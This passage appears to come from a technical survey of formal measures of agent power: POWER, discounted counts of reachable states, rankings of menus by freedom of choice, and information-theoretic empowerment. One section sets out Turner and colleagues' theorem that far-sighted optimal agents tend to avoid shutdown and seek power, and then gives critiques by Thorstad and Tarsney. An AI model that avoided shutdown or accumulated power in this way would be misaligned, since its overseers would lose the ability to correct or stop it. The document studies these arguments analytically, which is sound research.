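In this limit the two distributions still rank single states identically, since k/(k + 1) and k/|S| both rise with k, but they can rank gambles between states differently. At lower γ they can also rank single states differently. In the earlier example, X has three dead ends and Y has ten dead ends beyond a junction. Suppose the agent can stay in any state and γ = 0.5. With indicator rewards, |S| × POWER is 4 for X and 7 for Y. With uniform rewards, POWER is 0.80 for X and 0.76 for Y. From X, the agent can immediately occupy any of four states, one of which is usually good enough. To reach the ten dead ends from Y, it must first spend a step at the junction, which may have a poor reward. As γ rises, Y overtakes X at γ = 0.2 with indicator rewards, but only at about 0.64 with uniform rewards.

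Turner and colleagues illustrate POWER with uniform rewards by comparing three states. A terminal state, which the agent can never leave, as if someone had shut it down, has POWER 1/2. In the state on the right of their diagram, the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. It can have the better of two rewards for ever, so its POWER is 2/3. In the state on the left, the agent can also stay or move to a neighbour, but it has to come straight back from the neighbour. If the neighbour has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only on every other step, so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1. K is 1 + γ for both the left and right states, even though the agent can stay in both states on the right and only one on the left.

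### POWER on a grid

*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022) continues a sequence of AI Alignment Forum posts that computes POWER on grids of cells, using independent uniform rewards. The agent can stay put or move to an adjacent cell. On a three-by-three grid, the centre has more POWER than a corner. We can check this by hand for an agent so short-sighted that only the next step matters. From the centre, it can be in any of five cells at the next step, so its POWER is 5/6. From the middle of a side it has four possible cells and a POWER of 4/5, and from a corner it has three and a POWER of 3/4.

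A maze shows the effect of the discount factor more clearly. With γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at the junctions, where it was roughly equal, lower in the corridors and lowest at the dead ends. With γ = 0.99, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the centre of the maze, and a junction within seven steps of every cell had more POWER than one at least ten steps from the far corner. The highest values of K(s) would likewise move from the junctions to the centre as γ rises.

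Other experiments in the sequence put a human and a dominant AI agent on the same grid. Even when their final goals did not conflict, the two agents on average valued positions in conflicting ways. The sequence presents this as evidence that competition can arise from the usefulness of positions alone, at least in the small worlds tested.

### Agents that do not know the best policy

V_R(s) is calculated as if the agent finds the best policy for every reward function. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that the reader therefore has the power to win the lottery. They instead use the best policy the agent knows about for each reward function.

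In one example, an agent has an astronomical number of actions and five possible final states. Half of its actions take it to a left-hand state, from which it can easily reach either of two final states. The other half take it to a right-hand state, where one action leads to a third final state, one leads to a fourth and all the rest lead to a fifth. With uniform rewards and γ near 1, an agent that acts at random has POWER 1/2. Once it has learned everything except the two rare actions, it can choose among three final states, and its POWER is 3/4. With complete knowledge it can choose among all five, and its POWER is 5/6. The partly informed agent is better placed on the left, where it can choose between two final states instead of one, while the fully informed agent is better placed on the right, where it can choose among three instead of two.

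### Actions that seek power

Turner and colleagues call one action more *power-seeking* than another if the expected POWER of the state it leads to is at least as high. From the hall, with indicator rewards and γ = 0.9, staying leads to a POWER of 0.98, walking to B to 0.96, walking to A to 0.922 and dropping into the pit to 0.2. An agent that always took the most power-seeking action would therefore stay in the hall forever, and the only goal it would achieve is being there. Measuring POWER doesn't settle whether an agent with its own goal would seek it.

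POWER depends on the distribution of rewards, so the answer cannot rest on one distribution. If the agent is certain to have the goal of being in the pit, the pit has the maximum POWER of 1. Turner and colleagues instead consider every way of shuffling the same rewards among the states. Suppose that the futures open to the agent after going right include a relabelled copy of those open after going left, and that the agent can reach the states on each side only by going that way. Then, for any reward function, going right is the only optimal choice of the two under at least as many shuffles as going left is.

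The proof takes each reward function that favours going left and swaps the rewards of the matching states, which produces one that favours going right. Different functions produce different swapped functions, so those favouring left can never outnumber those favouring right. A related result covers far-sighted agents that can end up in several places. If the five states of the hall world have five different rewards, there are 120 ways to shuffle them, and the pit has the highest reward in 24. For γ close enough to 1, an agent in the hall drops into the pit in those 24 cases and avoids it in the other 96. Taking the pit to represent shutdown, Turner and colleagues conclude that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to avoid shutdown.

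The same symmetry determines when the choice of distribution cannot reverse the ranking of two states. Shuffling the states leaves both distributions unchanged, whether rewards are independent and uniform or chosen at random from the indicator rewards. So if one state's futures contain a relabelled copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second under both distributions. Where every state is holdable, the first state's K is at least as high too. The ranking of X and Y could reverse because neither state's futures contain a copy of the other's.

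Turner and colleagues show by counterexample that optimal agents do not necessarily seek POWER. An agent can go north, to a state with POWER 3/4, or north-east, to a state with POWER 2/3. The northern state gives access to three lasting outcomes, but two of them are quicker to reach by going north-east. Going north is optimal only when the third outcome is the best, which happens for a third of reward functions. POWER depends on the average of optimal values, so a state can have high POWER even if the optimal path for most goals bypasses it.

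The theorem also has limits, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and irregular chance events can break the symmetry it needs. It gives every shuffle of the rewards equal weight, although designers usually try to specify good rewards. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

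### What the theorem implies about real agents

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorem lends little support to fears that AI systems will disempower humanity. The fact that power would help an agent does not imply that the agent will pursue it by any means. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. Also, POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, so an agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales has reason to seek it too.

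Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, so what it would do with shuffled values matters only if it could easily have ended up with them. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her. Each further crime increases the number of shuffles under which a crime is the best option, but it does not make the helper more likely to commit one. Similarly, a trained system's chance of having dangerous values depends on its training, which the theorem does not model. This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it does not affect POWER as a measure of what an agent could do.

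Thorstad's Dreamland example does affect the measure. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move between any two of them in one step but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, its futures contain a copy of the futures available elsewhere, so by the theorem most shuffles favour entering it. Thorstad sees a dilemma. If agents would enter, we have an easy way to make them harmless. If they would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, and was so even when shutdown was a single state.

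The discounted count has the same weakness. If a Dreamland of 100 holdable states replaces the pit and γ = 0.9, then K is 90.1 inside Dreamland and 84.7 in the hall. Dropping in is now the most power-seeking action, although the agent can never return to the hall or any of the three rooms. The hall has the higher K only when γ exceeds 0.96. Anyone defending the count has to explain why those 100 states should not count as 100 options.

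Turner later doubted the link between rewards and goals. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that the rewards used in training do not become the system's goals. Rewarding a system for picking up litter strengthens the routines it uses to recognise litter and pick it up, and whatever goals it has grow out of those routines. So a result that holds for most reward functions need not hold for most of the goals that trained systems are likely to have. Turner has also extended the theorem to agents that act far from optimally, such as those that settle for a good enough plan, but this does not answer Thorstad's question about which goals training makes likely.

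### Whether one number can rank every situation

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism by looking for the part of the argument that survives it. Tarsney replaces Markov decision processes with decision trees that end in one of a finite set of outcomes. An agent's power in a given position is the range of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. A "random agent" maximises expected utility, with utilities drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utilities and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes.

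Tarsney then compares four ways one position can give more power than another, and asks how often a random agent would choose the more powerful one.

| The more powerful position's lotteries | Chance that a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| include all of the other's, and more | above 1/2 |
| extend beyond the other's in every direction | 1 |
| include a relabelled copy of the other's, and more | at least 1/2 |
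| extend beyond a relabelled copy in every direction | above 1/2 |

These results hold for every distribution that meets the conditions. They imply that survival gives at least as much power as destruction, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which it could have roughly matched by surviving and doing nothing. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore what it learns. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then perhaps none of the four comparisons applies.

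Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking can fill this gap. Suppose there are five outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and face equal chances of the other four. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/7, leaving 1/7 for each of the others. An easy-to-please agent, which gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the others 1, has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 6/7 in the second. A hard-to-please agent, which values only one outcome, giving it a utility of 1, expects 1/4 in the first and 3/7 in the second. So the observer cannot tell which position a random agent is more likely to choose without knowing more about how its utilities are distributed.

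Single-number measures such as POWER and K avoid the gap by building in an assumption about what agents want. With indicator rewards, each agent values only one outcome, so the resulting measure rates the power to boost one outcome above the power to prevent one. With independent uniform utilities, the two positions score nearly the same, at 0.595 for boosting an outcome and 0.583 for ruling one out. An observer who expects agents to care mostly about avoiding a few disasters would need a different distribution, and would rank some positions in the opposite order.

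The disagreement disappears when an agent has absolute power. For any utility function, no position is better than one from which the agent can bring about any outcome with certainty, just as no state has more POWER than one from which the agent can reach any state in a single step and stay there. Tarsney therefore expects the argument for power-seeking to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less predictive for agents in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options, such as a quiet private life.

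Even absolute power in this sense need not reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings another suggests. Each could bring about any possible order, so each has absolute power over the pizza. If they wanted different toppings and would not give way, one person would have the power to get a topping only if the others lacked the power to stop it.

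## Power as the number of options

K and POWER both assume something about what agents are likely to want. Some economists have tried to avoid such assumptions. They treat a person's situation as a *menu*, a set of options from which the person will pick one, and ask which of two menus offers more freedom. By freedom they mean being able to do things, which is close to power-to, and the economist Frank Knight thought "power" was the better word. Sen (1987) recounts in *Freedom of Choice* that Knight called it a misuse of words to say that people who cannot afford something lack the freedom to buy it, since in his view they lack the power.

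Standard consumer theory gives little reason to count options, because it values a menu by the option the person picks. If every other option disappears, the person is exactly as well off as before. Sen thinks this misses a real loss. For example, someone who is fasting is able to eat but doesn't, and if the food disappears, the same person is starving. Sen also distinguishes how much freedom a person has from how much that freedom contributes to their well-being. Counting options is an attempt to measure only the amount of freedom.

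### Three axioms that lead to counting

*On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proves that any transitive ranking of menus by freedom that meets three plausible conditions must rank them by their number of options, a principle Pattanaik and Xu call naive. Transitive means that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) gives a short proof and examines which conditions are responsible for the result.

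- *No choice*: all menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
- *Some choice*: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two menus, or removing one that they share, leaves their order unchanged.

The only ranking that meets all three conditions orders menus by size. For example, it must place a menu of juice, milk and water above a menu of tea and coffee. The menus {tea} and {juice} offer equal freedom by the no-choice condition, and adding coffee to both shows that {tea, coffee} and {juice, coffee} do too. Similarly, {coffee} and {milk} offer equal freedom, and adding juice to both shows that {juice, coffee} and {juice, milk} do too. So {tea, coffee} offers as much freedom as {juice, milk}. The menu {milk, water} offers more freedom than {milk} by the some-choice condition, and adding juice to both shows that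 {juice, milk, water} offers more than {juice, milk}, and therefore more than {tea, coffee}.

The same steps decide every other comparison. Swapping options one at a time shows that menus of equal size offer equal freedom, and adding options one at a time shows that a larger menu offers more freedom than a smaller one. The conditions imply that any two menus can be compared, so the proof doesn't need a separate assumption for this.

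Foster then weakens the conditions. If adding a second option is only required not to reduce freedom, the only new ranking allowed is one that treats all menus as equal. If independence also applies only to adding options, and allows a difference to become a tie, then the ranking can count options only up to a cap. With a cap of ten, ten rooms give more freedom than nine, but a hundred give no more than ten. Independence plays a similar role here to additivity in the theorem of Bloch and colleagues on decay centrality, and someone who doubts the value of the hundredth room can reject either.

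Even a capped count treats all options as interchangeable, and Foster traces this to the no-choice condition. The condition is reasonable if the observer knows nothing that distinguishes one option from another. It is much harder to defend once the observer knows what the person prefers, because it ranks a menu containing only the person's dream job equal to a menu containing only the worst job on offer. Foster instead ranks single-option menus by the person's preferences, and adds the condition that if neither of two menus beats a menu A, combining them doesn't produce one that does. Together with the weakened versions of the other two conditions, these assumptions imply that a menu is worth exactly as much as its best option, as in standard consumer theory.

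### Choosing a menu before knowing one's tastes

Extra options are useful to someone who doesn't yet know what they will want. Foster's example is Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films. In a dance-loving mood, Kamala scores a film by the number of dance scenes minus the number of fight scenes, and in a fight-loving mood by fight scenes minus dance scenes.

| Film | Score in a dance-loving mood | Score in a fight-loving mood |
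|---|---|---|
| W | 5 | −5 |
| Y | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −3 | 3 |

Suppose the moods are equally likely and Kamala picks the film after learning which mood it is. Any film on its own is worth 0 on average. W and Z together are worth (5 + 3)/2 = 4, W and Y are worth 2.5, and Y and Z are worth 1.5. Adding Y to W and Z leaves the value at 4 because Y is not the best film in either mood. Counting the films would rank the three pairs equally and the menu of all three films highest.

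Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, identifies exactly which rankings of menus can arise in this way. There is a finite set of options, and the person can rank all menus consistently. A menu must be at least as good as any part of it. And if adding some options to a menu brings no gain, adding them to a larger menu that contains it must bring no gain either. A ranking meets these conditions if and only if there is a finite list of tastes u_1, u_2, …, u_m, each assigning a number to every option, such that the ranking orders menus by

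V(A) = Σ_j max over x in A of u_j(x).

A menu's value is the sum, over possible future tastes, of the utility of its best option under each taste. The person behaves as if unsure which taste they will have. The formula has no separate term for probabilities, because doubling a taste's probability has the same effect as doubling all its utilities. The ranking of menus therefore doesn't show whether a taste is likely or intense. Average optimal value has the same ambiguity.

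Counting is a special case. Suppose there is one taste per option, and each taste values its own option at 1 and everything else at 0. The best option for the tea taste is then worth 1 if tea is on the menu and 0 if it isn't, and likewise for every other drink. Adding up over tastes gives

V(A) = number of options in A.

The menu of juice, milk and water satisfies three of the five single-minded drinkers, so it scores 3. Pattanaik and Xu's axioms do not mention preferences, but they give the same ranking as assuming that every possible taste is for a single thing and that all these tastes matter equally.

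Other assumptions about tastes can also rank menus by size. Foster discusses a proposal by Kenneth Arrow, who gave each possible taste a probability and measured freedom by the expected value of the best option on the menu. Suppose there are five drinks, every strict order of preference is equally likely, and a drink's value runs from 1 for the least preferred to 5 for the most preferred. A menu of k drinks is then worth 6k/(k + 1) on average, which is 3 for one drink, 4 for two, 4.5 for three, 4.8 for four and 5 for all five. This ranks menus the same way as counting drinks, but each extra drink adds less than the one before, as each extra state did for POWER with independent uniform rewards.

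### From menus to reachable states

Neither Kreps nor Foster takes the step from menus to an agent moving between states, but it follows directly from the definitions. In a deterministic world, let an option be a state together with a time of arrival. The menu from the hall then includes being in H at once, reaching A, B or P after one step, and reaching C after two, as well as later arrivals at each of them. Let there be one taste per state. The taste for g values reaching g after t steps at γ^t and values every other option at 0. Its best option is the earliest arrival at g, which is worth V_g(s), so Kreps's sum is

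Σ_g V_g(s) = K(s).

For the hall this is 1 + 3γ + γ², as before. The discounted count is therefore Kreps's sum with states as the options, one taste for each state alone, and value discounted for delay. If moves can fail, the options are policies instead, and under the taste for g each policy is worth E[γ^T]. The best policy for g is still worth V_g(s), so the sum is still K(s).

Average optimal value uses the same construction with more general tastes. Each taste is a reward function R, weighted by its probability, and the best policy for R is worth V_R(s). Choosing between K and average optimal value therefore means choosing a list of tastes.

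The construction also depends on when the agent learns its taste. In Kreps's setting, a person has a menu, then learns their taste, then chooses. Sen has pointed out, in work that Foster discusses, that a different order can call for a different ranking. If Kamala had to choose a film before knowing her mood, the menu of W and Z would be worth 0 on average instead of 4.

The hall gives a similar result. With γ = 0.9, an agent that learns its goal before setting out has an average value of 4.51/5 = 0.902. If each state is equally likely to be the goal but the agent never learns which one it is, it can only choose a single journey and hope to pass through the goal early. Its best journey is the tour that scored 3.78 for first visits, which gives an average of 3.78/5, or about 0.756. Knowing the goal therefore raises the average by about 0.146. In the one-way corridor it adds nothing, because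 the agent would walk the same way whatever its goal. K measures what an agent could do if it knew its goal before acting, but people choosing a school or a career often don't know theirs.

In Kreps's theory the menu is fixed, but a random deadline makes the set of states within range random. Nehring (1999) extends the theory to choices in which the menu is random, and characterises people who prefer "more opportunities in expectation". K is a simple measure of expected opportunities, since it is an expected number of states.

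### Three bad options and three good ones

Sen (1990) replied to Pattanaik and Xu in *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*, which appeared in the same special issue as their paper. Foster illustrates Sen's objection to counting with one menu of three options that are great, terrific and wonderful, and another of three that are bad, awful and dismal. A plain count ranks the two menus equally. The discounted count has the same fault, because turning rooms A, B and C into dungeons would leave K unchanged if the doors stayed where they were.

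A defender of counting could answer that the menus offer equal freedom and that one of them does the person more good. Sen himself distinguishes the amount of freedom from its contribution to well-being. But he describes capability as the freedom to achieve what people value and have reason to value, so on that view the quality of the options partly determines how much freedom a person has.

One remedy is to weight options by their value and add up the weights, a generalisation that Foster suggests. If each good option has a weight of 5 and each bad one a weight of 1, the menus score 15 and 3. For K, this means multiplying each V_g(s) by a weight for g before adding. Sen accepts that any overall measure of a person's capabilities needs weights, and calls the choice of weights "inescapably evaluational". But the observer must then decide what is good for the agent, which the plain count was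 meant to avoid. A weighted sum can also rank many bad options above one good one, since six bad options score 6 and one good option scores 5.

Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994), in *Ranking Opportunity Sets*, combine the person's preferences with the size of the menu in other ways. We could compare the best options first and use number only to break ties, do the reverse, or rank two menus only when both comparisons agree. If one menu has a single great option and the other has three bad ones, the first rule ranks the great option higher, the second ranks the bad ones higher, and the third leaves the two menus unranked. Under a stricter test proposed by Sen, menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B if each option in B can be paired with a different option in A that is at least as good. Three good options pass this test against three bad ones, but one great option does not, because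 it can be paired with only one of them. Foster calculates that when a person has a strict order of preference over five options, Sen's test leaves about 15% of comparisons between menus undecided.

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982 that only options a reasonable person might choose should count, and Pattanaik and Xu later developed a version of this idea. The proposal answers Sen's objection only if options are also compared with alternatives outside the menu. Reasonable people who had only the three bad options would have to pick one, and they might pick different ones, so all three would count.

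Foster's own measure does count options outside the menu. An option anywhere in the world adds 1 to a menu's score if, for every taste the person might turn out to have, the menu contains something at least as good. Suppose the world contains only the six options above, and the possible tastes are all the rankings that put every good option above every bad one.

| Menu | Number of options | Foster's count |
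|---|---|---|
| bad | 1 | 1 |
| bad, awful, dismal | 3 | 3 |
| great | 1 | 4 |
| great, bad | 2 | 4 |
| great, terrific | 2 | 5 |
| great, terrific, wonderful | 3 | 6 |

Under Foster's count, one great option beats three bad ones, and adding a bad option to a great one changes nothing. The count equals the number of options if every conceivable taste is possible, and it ranks menus by their best option if only one taste is possible. Plain counting therefore assumes that the observer can't rule out any taste. This is implausible for humans, whom we can expect to prefer a library to a dungeon. It is less implausible for an unfamiliar machine, though someone still has to decide which tastes are possible.

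Other replies measure the diversity of options instead of their number. Foster cites Klemisch-Ahlert, who argued in 1993 that a measure of freedom should depend on the characteristics of the options and how dissimilar they are. For example, a traveller who can take only a train seems as free as one who can take only a blue car. If both can also take a red car, the traveller with the train seems to have more choice. This is a counterexample to independence, and duplicated states cause the same difficulty for K. But measuring diversity does not help with Sen's case, because famine, plague and prison are very different from one another.

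Sen's objection is more serious when someone uses the count to decide what to do. Heinz von Foerster, a pioneer of cybernetics, adopted the maxim "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices". Taken literally, this means that adding a dismal option is as good as adding a wonderful one. It also doesn't specify whose choices should increase. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, take it to mean that an agent should prefer states in which it has many options. They cite the maxim as one of the ideas behind empowerment, which in the simplest deterministic worlds is the logarithm of the number of outcomes an agent can bring about.

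## Power as information from actions to outcomes

Counting reachable states is simple when each action has only one possible result. When moves can fail, an agent may cause an outcome only some of the time, and it is less clear how much to count that outcome. Empowerment handles this by measuring how much an observer could learn about the agent's choice from what happened next. The agent has more influence the more the result depends on what it did, and none if the result would have been the same anyway.

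### Measuring influence in bits

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an observer is about something. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all of them. Four equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 2 bits. Two possibilities with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.469 bits, because the observer can usually predict which will occur.

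The *mutual information* between an action and its outcome is the amount by which knowing the action reduces the observer's uncertainty about the outcome:

I(action; outcome) = H(outcome) − H(outcome given action),

where H stands for entropy. The quantity is symmetric, so it is also the amount that the outcome reveals about the action.

Suppose an agent in the hall of the five-state world chooses uniformly at random among staying, walking to A, walking to B and dropping into the pit. Before the move, an observer has 2 bits of uncertainty about where the agent will be next. Knowing the action removes all of it, so the mutual information between the action and the next state is 2 bits. If the agent always stays, there is no uncertainty to remove and the mutual information is 0, although the agent could have gone elsewhere. Mutual information therefore depends on how the agent behaves.

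*Channel capacity* removes this dependence because it is the largest mutual information that any set of action probabilities can produce. The term comes from communications engineering, where the action corresponds to the signal sent and the outcome to the signal received. Capacity is then the highest rate, in bits per use of the channel, at which the sender can communicate reliably over many uses.

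When the floor is wet, one in ten attempts to walk to B ends in the pit. Choosing the four actions equally often then gives 1.879 bits. The best mix walks to B about 21% of the time instead of 25%, and gives 1.886 bits. Since 2^1.886 is about 3.7, the agent has the equivalent of 3.7 distinct outcomes to choose from, compared with 4 when the floor is dry.

### A measure without goals

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, define the empowerment of a state as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later senses. In the *n-step* version, the agent commits to a sequence of n actions, and the outcome is what it senses after the last one. They favor this measure over the usual alternative, a utility function, because someone must design and adjust a utility function for each new task. Empowerment needs no goals or rewards, only the probabilities of what follows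 each action. In a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), they argue that it applies to any body with sensors and moving parts.

Jung, Polani and Stone (2010), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, describe empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of successor states an agent can bring about. Their example is a goalkeeper facing a penalty, who doesn't know where the ball will go and so stands in the middle of the goal, the best place from which to reach any part of it.

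Jung and colleagues also computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid. The taxi can drive in four directions, pick up a passenger or drop one off, and one driving action in five sends it in a random direction. Across the situations they plotted, the effective number of successor states ranged from about 5 to 16. It was higher in the middle of the grid than in the corners. It also rose near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was aboard, near the destination, because the taxi could do something there that it could not do elsewhere. A taxi driver would need to visit both the passenger and the destination, but Jung and colleagues had specified no reward for doing so.

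Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) stress that empowerment measures both an agent's control and its ability to sense that control. If an agent in the hall cannot tell the three rooms apart, it can distinguish only three outcomes after two steps: being in the hall, in some room or in the pit. Its two-step empowerment is then log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits instead of log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The discounted count K(s) would not change, because it includes states whether or not the agent can distinguish them. The comparisons below assume that the agent senses its exact state.

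### Certain moves and the logarithm of a count

In a deterministic world, n-step empowerment is log₂ N, where N is the number of states the agent can be in at step n. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof adapted from Salge and colleagues. Knowing the action sequence leaves no uncertainty about the final state, so the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the final state, which is at most log₂ N. The agent can reach this maximum by picking one action sequence for each of the N states and choosing among those sequences with equal probability.

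For the dry five-state world, this gives the following values in bits.

| Start | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 2 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| B | 1.58 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| A | 1 | 2 | 2.32 |
| C | 1 | 1.58 | 2.32 |
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With three steps, an agent in the hall or any of the rooms can reach all five states, so these four starting points have the same empowerment of log₂ 5. K(s) still separates them because it discounts more distant goals. Empowerment gives full weight to every state within its fixed horizon of n steps and no weight to states farther away.

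When every state is holdable, the agent can be in a state at step n if it can reach that state in n steps or fewer. Writing E_n(s) for n-step empowerment, the number of states in range is then 2^E_n(s). K(s) is the expected number of states in range at a random deadline, so

K(s) = Σ_n (1 − γ)γ^n × 2^E_n(s).

Taking the logarithm doesn't change how we rank situations at a single horizon when the agent is sure which one it will get, but it does affect gambles. Suppose an agent can take a position with 10 reachable states, or toss a fair coin for a position with either 100 or 1. The gamble gives an average of 50.5 reachable states, so an agent that maximises the expected count will take it. Its average empowerment is (log₂ 100 + log₂ 1)/2 = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, the same as that of the sure position, so an agent that maximises expected empowerment is indifferent.

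### An upper bound from the best chances

When moves are uncertain, empowerment no longer equals the logarithm of a count, but the agent's best chances of causing each outcome still limit it. Heitzig and Potham prove this for an agent that makes a single choice. Let p(g|a) be the probability that action a leads to outcome g, and let m(g) be the largest value of p(g|a) that any action gives. Then

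empowerment ≤ log₂ Σ_g m(g).

The sum on the right adds up the agent's chances of success when it is given each outcome in turn as its goal and chooses the best action for that goal. Heitzig and Potham's own measure, individual power, would contain the same sum inside its logarithm in this setting if it gave no extra weight to reliability. They note that a 2024 paper on assisting people without inferring their rewards contains a similar derivation.

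The proof uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* D(p‖q) = Σ_g p(g) log₂(p(g)/q(g)), which measures how far a distribution p is from a reference distribution q and is never negative. Let Z be the sum of the best chances m(g), and let the reference be q(g) = m(g)/Z.

1. Mutual information is the average divergence of each action's outcome distribution from the overall mix of outcomes. Replacing the mix with any other reference, such as q, can only raise the average.
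2. For each action a, the divergence from q is log₂ Z + Σ_g p(g|a) log₂(p(g|a)/m(g)).
3. Since p(g|a) never exceeds m(g), the last sum is never positive, so the divergence is at most log₂ Z.

This holds for every set of action probabilities, including the best one. On the wet floor, the best chances from the hall are 1 for staying, 1 for A, 1 for the pit and 0.9 for B. These sum to Z = 3.9, so the bound is log₂ 3.9 = 1.963 bits, a little above the true 1.886. In a deterministic world, each reachable outcome has a best chance of 1, so Z is the number of reachable outcomes and the bound is exact.

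In privacy research, the bounding quantity is called *maximal leakage*. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define it as the largest factor by which seeing a released piece of data can raise someone's chance of correctly guessing a secret or something derived from it. The definition usually takes the logarithm of that factor, as in *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024). If the action is the secret, the outcome is the data, and there are finitely many possibilities, the logarithm equals log₂ Σ_g m(g).

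If the agent on the wet floor is equally likely to choose each of its four actions, an observer who sees nothing guesses the action correctly a quarter of the time. An observer who sees the outcome guesses the action most likely to have caused it and is right with probability (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.975, which is 3.9 times as often. The same sum therefore describes both an agent trying to bring about a given outcome and an observer trying to infer the action from the outcome. Both have only one attempt, whereas capacity measures how well a sender could communicate over many uses of the channel, with time to correct errors.

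### Extending the bound to many steps

K(s) covers many steps, and Heitzig and Potham only conjecture that similar inequalities hold there, for a measure that adds up one-step empowerment along the way. Their one-step proof does apply unchanged to a different many-step version of empowerment, in which the agent's "action" is its choice of a whole policy at the outset and the "outcome" is its state at a random deadline, with probability γ of continuing at each step.

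For any fixed policy, the probability that the deadline finds the agent at g is 1 − γ times the expected discounted number of steps it spends there. The best chance over all policies is therefore (1 − γ)U_g(s), where U_g(s) is the occupancy value. Putting these best chances into the bound gives

empowerment ≤ log₂((1 − γ) × Σ_g U_g(s)).

If every state is holdable, (1 − γ)U_g(s) equals V_g(s), and the bound becomes log₂ K(s). So an agent with a low discounted count cannot have high empowerment at the same timescale. With γ = 0.9, the bound is log₂ 4.51 = 2.17 bits from the hall and log₂ 1 = 0 bits from the pit.

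### A lower bound from attained goals

High goal-reaching values also guarantee some empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves this using a hypothetical observer who tries to infer a person's goal from the whole sequence of states. The person has one of N equally likely goals and attains it with average probability c. The observer guesses whichever goal the person attained, so the guess is right at least a fraction c of the time.

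*Fano's inequality* limits how uncertain the observer can still be. If the guess is wrong with probability e, it takes at most h(e) bits to say whether it is right, where h(e) is the entropy of two possibilities with probabilities e and 1 − e. If it is wrong, it takes at most log₂(N − 1) more bits to identify the true goal among the rest. The observer began with log₂ N bits of uncertainty, so with e = 1 − c the events have revealed at least

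log₂ N − h(e) − e × log₂(N − 1)

bits about the goal. The goal can affect events only through the person's actions, so the actions must have conveyed at least as much, and capacity is at least as large again. The bound applies when c is at least 1/N, the success rate of a random guess, and is 0 below that.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume a finite number of steps and a fixed goal. They also assume that no sequence of states attains two goals and that no goal is true at the start. Their version of empowerment lets the agent react to what it sees, and it counts information about every state along the way instead of only the last. This makes it at least as large as the original measure over the same number of steps, and equal to it when there is only one step. The inequality held in all 50,000 states of their simulated one-step worlds.

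To check both bounds, suppose an agent has two actions, each of which hits its own target 90% of the time and the other's target otherwise. The lower bound is 1 − h(0.1) = 0.531 bits, which equals the true capacity, and the upper bound is log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.848 bits. Now suppose that misses lead to a third outcome instead. The lower bound stays at 0.531 bits, but capacity rises to 0.9 bits because an observer who sees either target knows which action the agent took. The upper bound rises to log₂(0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) = 0.926 bits because the sum now includes the third outcome, which has a probability of 0.1 under either action.

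With more outcomes, the gap between the bounds can be wide. Suppose two machines each have ten buttons and ten lights in a ring, and pressing a button turns on its own light half the time. When it fails, one machine lights any of the other nine at random, while the other always lights the next light in the ring. On both machines, the best chance of turning on any given light is 0.5, so the lower bound is 0.74 bits and the upper bound is 2.32 bits. The capacity of the machine with random misses equals the lower bound. The other machine's capacity equals the upper bound, because someone who uses only every second button can always tell from the light which one they pressed. Goal-reaching values alone therefore don't determine empowerment, which also depends on what happens when the agent fails.

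The rule that two goals can't be attained at once is awkward for a count of reachable states, since an agent walking from the hall to C passes through B. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have a second lower bound for overlapping goals. It compares how often people attain the goal they are pursuing with how often the same journeys would attain a goal picked at random. Suppose the possible goals from the hall are A, B, C and P, and the agent has three steps and always attains its goal. Three of the four direct journeys attain one goal each, and the journey to C attains two, so a journey attains a random goal with probability 5/16. The bound is log₂(16/5) ≈ 1.68 bits. The true value is 2 bits, since all four journeys look different.

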